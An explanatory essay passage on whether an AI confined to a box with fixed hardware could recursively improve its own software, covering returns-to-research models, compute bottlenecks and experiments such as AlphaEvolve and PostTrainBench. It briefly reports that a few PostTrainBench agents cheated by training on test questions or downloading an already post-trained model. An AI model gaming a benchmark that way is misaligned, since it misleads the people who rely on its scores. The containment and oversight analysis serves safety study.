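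One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved was part of the software for training Gemini. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a small program called a kernel controls how the chip does this. The kernel cuts the tables into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the table. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the size, and scored each candidate by how fast the kernel ran. The best rule it found made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' version, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

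The two figures are so different because the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. AlphaEvolve would have to find many gains like this one to speed up training a lot. It also sped up a kernel for attention, one of the main operations in a language model, by about 32%, and found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Both of these improvements worked on existing machines. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip, but that improvement couldn't be used until the chip was manufactured.

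The search ran without people, but people chose the problems, wrote the scorers and decided which results to use. AlphaEvolve ran on Google's ordinary computers, not in an AI box, but this kind of work needs little from the outside world. To score a kernel, the system only has to time it and check that its answers are still correct.

If faster code freed up compute, a system could use it to run more experiments or train for longer. DeepMind called the gains from AlphaEvolve moderate and said they took months to feed back into a better version of it.

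### Training another model

Other systems change a model's weights. PostTrainBench, a test published in March 2026, measures how well AI agents can do one part of this job, called post-training. After its first stage of training, a language model can continue a text but is bad at following instructions. Post-training is the second stage, which developers use to make the model useful. In PostTrainBench, an agent gets a small model that has had only the first stage, a benchmark on which to improve the model's score, and ten hours on a single data-centre chip. The agent chooses its own method.

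The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, brought the small models to an average score of 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. The developers had much more time and compute, but they were training their models for general use, whereas each agent had to improve only one score. This narrower aim sometimes gave the agents an advantage. One using GPT-5.1 Codex Max got a small Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Newer agents would probably do better overall.

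The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and ran the experiments themselves. People supplied the small model, the benchmark and the chip. The agents also had access to the open internet, which makes PostTrainBench the least isolated of these experiments. They could look up methods and download other people's training data. A few cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that someone else had post-trained. Isolation would have prevented the agents from downloading anything, including legitimate help.

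Training a small model is also much less demanding than training one's own successor. The small models had at most about 4 billion weights, so one chip was enough. An agent that wanted to retrain a model like the one it runs on would need access to that model's weights and many more chips. The work would be similar, but each experiment would take far more computation, so the agent would have to make fewer mistakes.

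### Making its own exercises

A boxed system that cannot download training data might be able to make its own. Game-playing programs have done this. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with random weights and the rules of Go, and learned only by playing against itself. Before each move, it used its network to search through possible continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

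AlphaGo Zero trained without any human games, and its method needed no connection to the outside world. It illustrates why Mahoney's result is less of an obstacle than it seems. A short program and the rules of Go contained very little information, but enough computing turned them into superhuman play. However, AlphaGo Zero did not improve recursively in Yampolskiy's sense. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that this kind of self-play does not change the learning algorithm that humans designed.

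A computer can score a game of Go because the rules are exact and every game has a winner. Absolute Zero, a 2025 experiment with language models, applied a similar idea to programming puzzles, which a computer can also mark. A single model both invents the puzzles and solves them. Depending on the puzzle, it must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. An ordinary Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, checks the answers.

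The model earns one reward for solving puzzles and another for inventing good ones. If it solves a new puzzle in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the reward for inventing that puzzle is 1 − *p*, except that a puzzle it never solves earns nothing. A puzzle it solves one time in eight earns 7/8, and one it always solves earns zero. This keeps the puzzles difficult but possible as the model gets better.

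The average score of a 7-billion-weight model already trained on code rose from 40.2% to 50.4% across a set of coding and mathematics benchmarks. Most of the gain was in mathematics, even though the exercises were all about programs. People supplied the interpreter, the reward rules and the original model, which had learned from a huge amount of human writing. The training loop needed no further data from people, so in principle it could have run in an AI box.

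Some well-known evidence seems to point the other way. When successive generations of models train on text from earlier ones, the text becomes less varied and the models get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite work in which even a tiny fraction of model-written text stopped larger training sets from helping. They also cite findings that language models often cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

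Absolute Zero avoided at least the second problem because its feedback came from the interpreter, not from the model's opinion of its own work. An interpreter is separate from the model but can easily run inside the box, and so can a program that checks mathematical proofs. This makes programming and mathematics the easiest subjects for a boxed system to practise. Questions such as whether a research idea is worth a month of compute would be harder, because nothing can check the answers as quickly or reliably.

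A system might also learn to write better tests. One attempt, the Red Queen Gödel Machine (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), evolves the evaluators along with the agents. It keeps the evaluators fixed for a while before letting them change, because agents can hardly make steady progress towards a standard that keeps changing.

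## With hardware fixed, would each improvement bring the next one sooner?

Software that is better at research should find its next improvement sooner. But the easiest improvements tend to be found first, so each one is harder to find than the last. Economists have a standard model for weighing these two effects, and most estimates of whether a software intelligence explosion could happen rely on it. The AI version of the model applies well to a boxed AI because it assumes a fixed amount of hardware.

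### More researchers, harder problems

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to describe how research makes a whole economy more productive. Chan and colleagues write it for AI as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

The symbols mean the following:

- *A* is the quality of the software. If *A* doubles, the same machines can do twice as much research.
- d*A*/d*t* is how fast *A* is rising at time *t*. Dividing it by *A* gives the growth rate, or how fast *A* is rising in percentage terms.
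- *E* is the amount of research labour, from people, AI systems or both.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they make less than twice the progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, the growth rate halves each time *A* doubles.

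With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls whenever β is above zero. This fits the history of many fields. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more researchers over time to keep progressing at the same rate.

AI researchers are different because their own work adds to the workforce. More efficient software lets the same machines run more copies, so labour is proportional to software quality, or *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant that depends on how many machines there are. Putting this into the first equation gives

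d*A*/d*t* = *k*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β),

and dividing by *A* gives a growth rate of *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β).

Each time the software doubles in quality, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is exactly 1, the software improves at a constant percentage rate. If *r* is below 1, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

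The step *E* = *kA* is easiest to justify when the improvements only make the system more efficient to run. Ord points out that the model then describes a "labour explosion", in which AI systems become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards this as something like a lower bound, since the systems could also work on their own intelligence whenever that was more useful. To cover smarter systems as well, Chan and colleagues have to assume that a gain in training efficiency is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

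### Seventeen months or nine years

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, since software improvements now double the efficiency of training about that often. The first nine doublings then take

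4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

After nine doublings, the software is 512 times better than at the start, and progress is more than ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The ninth doubling takes 16 days, and if the pattern continued forever, infinitely many more would fit into the following two months.

Now suppose that λ is 0.7 and β is 1.0. Each doubling takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the last, and the first nine take

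4.5 × (1.23⁹ − 1) ÷ (1.23 − 1) ≈ 107 months.

The nine doublings take about nine years in total, and the ninth alone takes almost two. The system still improves itself without help and ends up 512 times better, but this isn't an explosion, because progress slows throughout.

| λ | β | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | First nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% as long | 17 months |
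| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% as long | 25 months |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | equally long | 40 months |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 123% as long | 107 months |

The second row has the same *r* as the first but half the λ and half the β. Progress still accelerates, but it takes about 32 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast. So *r* determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly.

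This matters because a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but Jones's model assumes that researchers get in each other's way and that λ is at most 1. If *r* is about 1.4 but λ is lower, the 17 months is too short.

### Has anyone measured the returns to research?

The values in the 17-month example are averages of estimates by Ho and Whitfill, published by the research group Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They studied three fields of AI. They measured research input by counting the papers published in each field, and output by using earlier estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given result had fallen.

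The central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three fields, but the 90% intervals are wide. For computer vision, the central value is 1.26 and the interval runs from 0.73 to 2.09. For reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, the interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Language models have a central value of 1.89 and the only interval entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21.

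Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from others. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and the inspiration for these came largely from computer vision. They had only an average growth rate for software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant. They also describe a λ above 1 as unrealistic. They say they have too little data to estimate λ and β well separately, but hope the ratio is more reliable.

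They also tried a second method, using the growth of staff and computing at OpenAI. Staff grew at a rate of about 0.85 a year and spending on compute at about 1.3 (these are logarithmic rates, where 0.69 means doubling every year). They guessed that compute accounts for two thirds of the research input. With software efficiency growing at about 1.1 a year, this gives

*r* ≈ 1.1 ÷ (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

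This is slightly below 1, whereas the estimate for the same technology was 1.89 when they counted papers. The OpenAI figure leaves out academic research that the company drew on. University research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise the estimate.

Computer chess has much better data on progress, because engines play each other and get ratings. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an earlier estimate of 0.83 for chess, with a range from 0.53 to 1.12. The field with the best measurements therefore has one of the lowest estimates, which counts slightly against the explosion hypothesis, although chess engines are not much like language models.

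Nearly all of these numbers also rest on data collected while compute was growing extremely fast, and some software improvements help only on bigger machines. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high levels of training compute and fairly small ones at low levels. Attributing such gains to software alone makes an estimate too high for a box whose hardware never changes. The simple model also leaves out experiments' need for compute, which could lower the effective value of *r* further.

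On the other hand, most estimates count only improvements in the first stage of training and leave out gains from post-training and better scaffolds. A few brilliant researchers may also be worth more than many mediocre ones. If so, making the AI smarter would add more to its research than the model assumes.

### More copies, or more capable ones?

The standard model treats the quantity and quality of researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. It holds compute and the number of human researchers fixed.

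In this model, progress needs two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research each unit of compute produces on the tasks AI can do. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. For progress to keep accelerating, the returns on each must be above 1.

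Tadepalli estimated the first of these mainly from the cost of running models, because that cost determines how many AI researchers can run on a given set of machines. Earlier estimates used training costs. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52).

Tadepalli measured capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The estimated returns on capability are 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

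Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for finding what to measure. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty a lot by publishing how quickly their models are getting cheaper to run.

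In this model, AI never takes over every task, so research always requires some human researchers. Under that assumption, research would stop in a box with no human researchers, however many copies of the AI were running. A sealed system would need to be able to do every essential task from the start, even if it did some of them badly.

Another way to look for an explosion is to check whether today's AI already speeds up research enough to sustain one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how large that speedup would have to be. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1 for research effort in general, that 4.5-point gain has to double research productivity for the loop to sustain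 itself, so each point has to raise productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents arrived. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by about half instead of doubling it, so the loop was not yet strong enough to accelerate on its own, although they think the effect has been growing. The estimate comes from a period when people still did much of the research, so it is weak evidence of what would happen once AI did all of it.

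### How much progress could fit into a year?

Even if *r* is above 1, the acceleration might be too slight or too brief to matter much. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what happens after AI takes over all AI research at a company. It finds about a 60% chance that software alone would then bring more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten. These years are measured at the recent overall pace of progress, which was partly due to more compute.

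The simulation starts with AI systems that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. Four quantities vary from run to run:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much faster software progress becomes at the start | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
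| Returns to research effort, *r*, at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits, in years at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| How much doubling the workforce helps (1 means progress doubles) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The value of *r* falls steadily as the software approaches its limits, reaching zero at those limits. With the middle values, *r* drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there, so progress accelerates only slightly and then slows down.

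To reach its middle value for *r*, Forethought started with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper. It then raised the figure to 4 to account for post-training improvements. It lowered the figure to 3 because there would be no new compute for experiments, to 1.7 because the scale of the hardware is fixed, and to 1.2 because easy improvements would be lost before the simulation starts. Each step is reasonable, but several rest on guesses, and slightly different guesses could easily put *r* below 1.

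The headline probabilities depend little on the feedback loop. Software accounts for half of recent progress in the simulation, so it must advance six times as fast to fit three years of overall progress into one. The assumed initial speed-up is greater than six in 60% of cases. Fitting ten years of progress into one requires software to advance 20 times as fast, and the initial speed-up is that large in 17% of cases. The simulation's results, before rounding, are 57% and 18%. Apparently the feedback loop speeds up some runs and slows down others, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

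The 60% is therefore mostly a judgement about how much faster research would go as soon as AI took it over. One of Forethought's sources for this was a survey of five researchers, who expected overall AI progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast. Forethought says it puts little faith in the specific numbers. It concludes more broadly that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as before and might be ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

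An AI in a box with few machines might not get the initial boost. Replacing each researcher with 900 researchers' worth of AI labour takes a lot of machines, and the AI would have only those its operators had put in the box.

### Why the length of each round matters

With *r* above 1, the equation predicts infinitely good software after a finite time. In the 17-month example, this happens at about 19 months. Solomonoff's model of cheaper computing had the same feature. Nobody expects anything real to become infinite, but Ord argues that the prediction becomes unrealistic much earlier, because it assumes that improvements feed back into research instantly.

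Ord starts from a general form of the equation, d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*. (He calls the exponent *r*. Here it is *p* = 1 + λ − β, which is 1.39 in the 17-month example.) Growth is exponential if *p* is 1 and becomes infinite in finite time if *p* is even slightly greater. In reality, a system has to finish designing, training and testing its successor before the successor can start work, so ability rises in steps, each taking one generation time.

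His argument then goes like this:

1. Each round adds a finite amount to the system's ability.
2. After any finite number of rounds, the system's ability is therefore still finite.
3. To become infinitely capable by some date, the system would have to complete infinitely many rounds before that date.
4. This is possible only if the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their total to be finite.

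Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about fitting infinitely many steps into a limited time. The gains must also add up to more than any fixed limit. Ord proved that growth becomes infinite in finite time exactly when both conditions hold.

Suppose that each round takes three months and doubles the system's ability. After two years, it has completed eight rounds and is 256 times as capable. If each round instead squares its ability, starting from 2, its ability after two years is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. This growth is extremely fast, but the system's ability remains finite on every later date.

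Now let the first round take three months and each later one half as long as the last. The total is

3 + 1½ + ¾ + ⅜ + … = 6 months.

Infinitely many rounds finish within six months, so the system becomes infinitely capable by then even if each round adds only the same small amount. The size of each gain makes little difference, as long as the gains don't shrink too quickly.

Even if the time each round takes shrinks towards zero, the total time can still grow without limit. This happens, though very slowly, if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on.

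| Length of rounds, in months | Rounds completed in two years | Can growth become infinite by a fixed date? |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 8 | No |
| 3, 1½, 1, ¾, … | about 1,700 | No |
| 3, 1½, ¾, ⅜, … | infinitely many, all in the first six months | Yes |

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it more plausible that they would fall to some minimum, after which the system would improve by a similar percentage each generation. Progress would speed up while AI was taking over from people and shortening the generations, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and eventually level off.

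This removes the infinity, but it doesn't make the process safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, society would face a decade of progress every year. Ord suggests that leading AI companies should have to report their generation times. Generation times would be one of the easier things for an AI box's operators to monitor, because training a large model uses many of the machines for a long time.

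His analysis also implies a limit on what anyone could learn by watching the early stages. A process that grows by 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months could continue in that pattern forever without becoming infinite, even though it looks at first as if it will. Measures of ability can also mislead. A model's time horizon could become infinite just because the model had stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if it was still poor at inventing anything new.

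### Training runs and other waits

Training time could limit how short each round gets. In the 17-month example, the third doubling takes less than three months, which is how long a large training run can last, and the ninth takes about two weeks. If each doubling needed a new model and every training run took at least three months, the first nine doublings would take 29 months. After that, the software would improve 16-fold every year, without accelerating further.

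A system could avoid some of this waiting by continuing to improve the same model through post-training, which takes less time than training a new one. It could also use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If a new method needs half as much compute to produce an equally good model, the same machines can train that model in half the time. But the developer can't also use that gain to make the model better.

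Forethought tested a version of its simulation that includes this trade-off. In this version, each time software progress doubles in speed, the system must spend one doubling of its software on halving the training time. The results barely changed. Applying the same rule to the 17-month example stretches it to about 21 months, so retraining would slow an explosion but probably not prevent one. But the rule assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter, and Chan and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far such workarounds can go.

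Some research also has to happen in a particular order. A researcher often needs the result of one experiment to decide which to run next, and extra colleagues don't make the experiment finish sooner. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Jones model has no limit on how much work can happen at once, so with infinitely many researchers it predicts infinite progress in five minutes. Economists tested the model on economies that grow by a few percent a year, so it may work badly for a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

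AI researchers that think faster than people could choose the next experiment in minutes instead of days, but the experiment itself would take just as long on the same machines unless they found a way to run it with less compute. Generation time would therefore fall quickly at first, as the thinking time shrank, and then more slowly. This is one reason to expect an early burst of acceleration in a box, even if it doesn't last.

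### Ceilings

However high *r* starts, it must eventually fall below 1, because software can't become infinitely efficient. The question for a box is how much the software could improve on the box's machines before then.

Forethought estimates how far software could improve by starting from the human brain, which does very roughly 10²⁴ calculations over a lifetime of learning. It assumes that training the first AI able to take over all AI research would take about 10²⁸, so training could become about 10,000 times as efficient just by matching people. Forethought thinks software could go at least another 10,000 times beyond that, because people learn from limited and badly organised data, and evolution had to build their brains out of slow cells. Its full range for the total possible improvement is a factor of between a million (10⁶) and ten million billion (10¹⁶), which the researchers describe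 as the assumption they are least sure of. In the biggest historical gain they know of, training GPT-2 became 100 times as efficient over three years.

Ord lists several reasons why progress could stop well before any ultimate limit. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program of some other kind. The available training data may lack information about important subjects. Or the first system may have a weakness that it never fixes. So two boxes with identical machines could end up with very different systems.

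Some parts of an AI system also have much less room for improvement than others. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that rewriting a kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. They also show how uneven progress could cause a "growth spurt", which ends once most of the compute goes to processes that AI can't speed up.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that there is a limit on how efficient a method can be. For example, most of the work in training is multiplying matrices, which are big tables of numbers. The method taught in schools needs about *n*³ arithmetic operations to multiply two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns. Mathematicians have found methods with exponents smaller than 3, but no method can have an exponent below 2, because it has to produce all *n*² numbers in the answer. An AI could not get past this limit by rewriting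 its software, however intelligent it became.

Exponents are only a rough guide to speed, though, because they leave out constant factors. Suppose a method needs 1,000 × *n*^2.5 operations. With *n* = 10,000, that is 10¹³ operations, while the school method takes about 10¹². The new method is ten times slower at that size, although the exponents alone suggest it would be a hundred times faster, and it becomes faster only when the tables have more than a million rows. Real speed also depends on how quickly a chip can move numbers in and out of its memory, which the exponent ignores. So an engineer can't use the limit to work out how much faster the matrix multiplications in a particular box could get. A system could also find ways to manage with fewer or less precise multiplications, as engineers already do when they store a model's weights with fewer digits.

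## Would a fixed amount of computing power bring it to a halt?

Researchers have to test a new way of training AI to know whether it works. They train one model with it and another without it, compare the two, and often repeat the comparison at several model sizes. These experiments need compute, and a system in an AI box can't get more. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion.

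A boxed system could waste less compute by designing better experiments and stopping hopeless ones early. But eventually there would be little waste left to cut, and a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for results. Because new ideas get harder to find, each one would take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

Experiments already use most of the compute in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 R&D compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. In a box, the AIs doing the research would have to share machines with their experiments, so running more copies would leave less compute for experiments.

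Economists who study this objection usually hold compute constant, as it would be in a box, to see what software could do alone in the short run.

### How far can thinking replace experiments?

The standard tool is the constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it is

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is the amount of research labour. The number *a* is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. *K*, *L* and *Y* all start at 1, so *Y* = 6 would mean progress six times as fast as at the start.

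Suppose *a* is 0.5, *K* stays at 1, and labour grows. If ρ is −1, the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/*L*).

A hundred times as much labour gives 1.98, and no amount of labour can give more than 2. If ρ is 0.5, a hundred times as much labour gives

*Y* = (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5² ≈ 30,

and more labour would keep raising it.

| ρ | Speed with 100 times the labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
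|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 30 | 250,000 | no limit |

There is a ceiling whenever ρ is negative, because *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, leaving only the compute term. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes *K*^*a* × *L*^(1−*a*), which has no ceiling.

Forethought reports that estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Values in that range would limit AI progress to between 2 and 100 times its starting speed, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how clever they were. Researchers at Epoch AI had used a figure for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, to argue that a software explosion would soon fizzle out.

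### From a speed limit to a slowdown

A ceiling on speed would not stop progress. AI research at even five times today's speed would change the world quickly. But a system near the ceiling would improve more and more slowly, as a fixed team of human researchers would, because its effort would hardly grow while the problems kept getting harder.

If labour were the only input, progress would speed up whenever *r*, the returns to research effort, was above 1. When research also needs compute, doubling the labour no longer doubles the research effort. If a 1% rise in labour raises research effort by *s*%, progress speeds up only if *r* × *s* is above 1.

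If ρ is zero, *s* stays at 1 − *a*. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for two thirds of the research input. That would make *s* one third, so *r* would have to be above 3. Their central estimates of *r* for three fields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, well below 3.

If ρ is negative, *s* falls as labour becomes plentiful:

*s* = (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ ÷ [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ].

With ρ at −0.4 and *a* at 0.5, *s* starts at 0.5, so an *r* of 3 is more than enough for acceleration. After a hundredfold rise in labour, *s* is only 0.14, and *r* would have to be above 7 for acceleration to continue. A boxed system could therefore accelerate at first and then slow down, even with many good ideas left to test. If ρ is positive, *s* rises towards 1 instead, and an *r* just above 1 is eventually enough.

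This changes if better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed both to train a model of a given ability and to run it. The same box can then run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever ρ is, and acceleration again requires only that *r* be above 1.

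But experiments on models of the same ability may stop being useful as the system gets better, and it might have to test its ideas on models nearly as big as its largest. If its largest training run takes all the box's machines three months, it could complete at most four runs of that size in a year, or 400 runs a hundredth of the size. More efficient software would make each of those models better but would not let the system train more of them.

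So the objection depends on how big a useful experiment has to be. If small experiments are a good guide to what will work in a large model, the AI in the box can run more experiments as its software improves. Otherwise, the number it can run is close to fixed.

### What AI companies chose to buy

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this from the spending of four companies. Their 27 yearly observations cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

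Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace labour, a company should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee. If it can't, the company should buy only a little more and put a greater share of its budget into staff. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant.

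The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1 − ρ). If compute is fixed, there is a ceiling on what labour can do when σ is below 1, but not when it is above 1.

One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, is 2.58, equivalent to a ρ of about 0.6. At that value, a fixed amount of compute would be less of an obstacle to a boxed system's self-improvement. If compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company would buy about 380 times as much of it per employee.

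They then replaced research compute in the model with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its biggest models, by adding the company's training compute to the equation. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

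The same purchases can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether we count compute or experiments. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper and a company buys a hundred times as much per employee. It now spends ten times as much on compute per employee, and it seems to be replacing people with machines. But if its training runs have also grown a hundredfold, it can run only as many near-frontier experiments per employee as before, and each costs ten times as much. A company that pays ten times the price for the same number of experiments probably can't do without them.

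Whitfill and Wu point out that if the simpler model were right, adding training compute to it should not have changed σ, but σ changed enormously. That favours the pessimistic estimate, although both models could be wrong. When they calculated the price of compute differently in one check, the optimistic estimate fell from above 1 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a fall below 1 makes the case for easy substitution weaker than the headline figure suggests.

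The pessimistic estimate also has a serious weakness. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The assumption also fits poorly with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments that year, unless much of what the company called training was experimentation.

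Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. They add that nobody knows whether experiments need to scale this way.

### Gains that appeared only on bigger machines

Past software progress may also have depended on compute in another way. According to one estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from that estimate and tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

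They took a small transformer, removed or replaced its modern features one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the features saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes since the LSTM, the main design before the transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so their benefits partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain stayed below a factor of 100.

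They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes to see how the gap between them changed. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
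| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |

By this account, most of the measured progress came from two changes that became more valuable as companies bought more compute. Gundlach and colleagues show how the usual measure can mislead, using the example of a series of ever-larger transformers. The series gets about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size, because its design never changes.

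A system in a box would already have whatever advantage the transformer gives with its fixed computing power, and that advantage would stop growing. To keep improving, the system would have to find new methods. This could be hard in a small box, because a method that works very well at large scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow both the discovery and the use of such methods.

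In an essay from February 2026, Epoch AI accepts much of this but calls the extrapolation heroic. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per model, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, while the conclusions are about models trained with 10²² or more. The models were tiny, with at most 29 million weights, and the study includes nothing invented after 2023. Epoch AI also notes that models improved a lot in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data seems the more likely cause.

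The essay corrects earlier forecasts of a software explosion in two ways. Those forecasts mostly assumed that software became three times as efficient each year. The essay's best guess is ten times, with a range of 2 to 50, which would raise the estimates of *r*. But the forecasts also credited researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting for this would lower them. On balance, the essay concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author previously thought, but still possible.

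### Would a boxed system invent different things?

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a simple formula, in which ability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute, and "min" means the smaller of the two. If *T* is 100 and *A* rises from 50 to 100, ability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If *A* then rises to a million, ability stays at 10,000, because the machines are too small to use the better algorithms.

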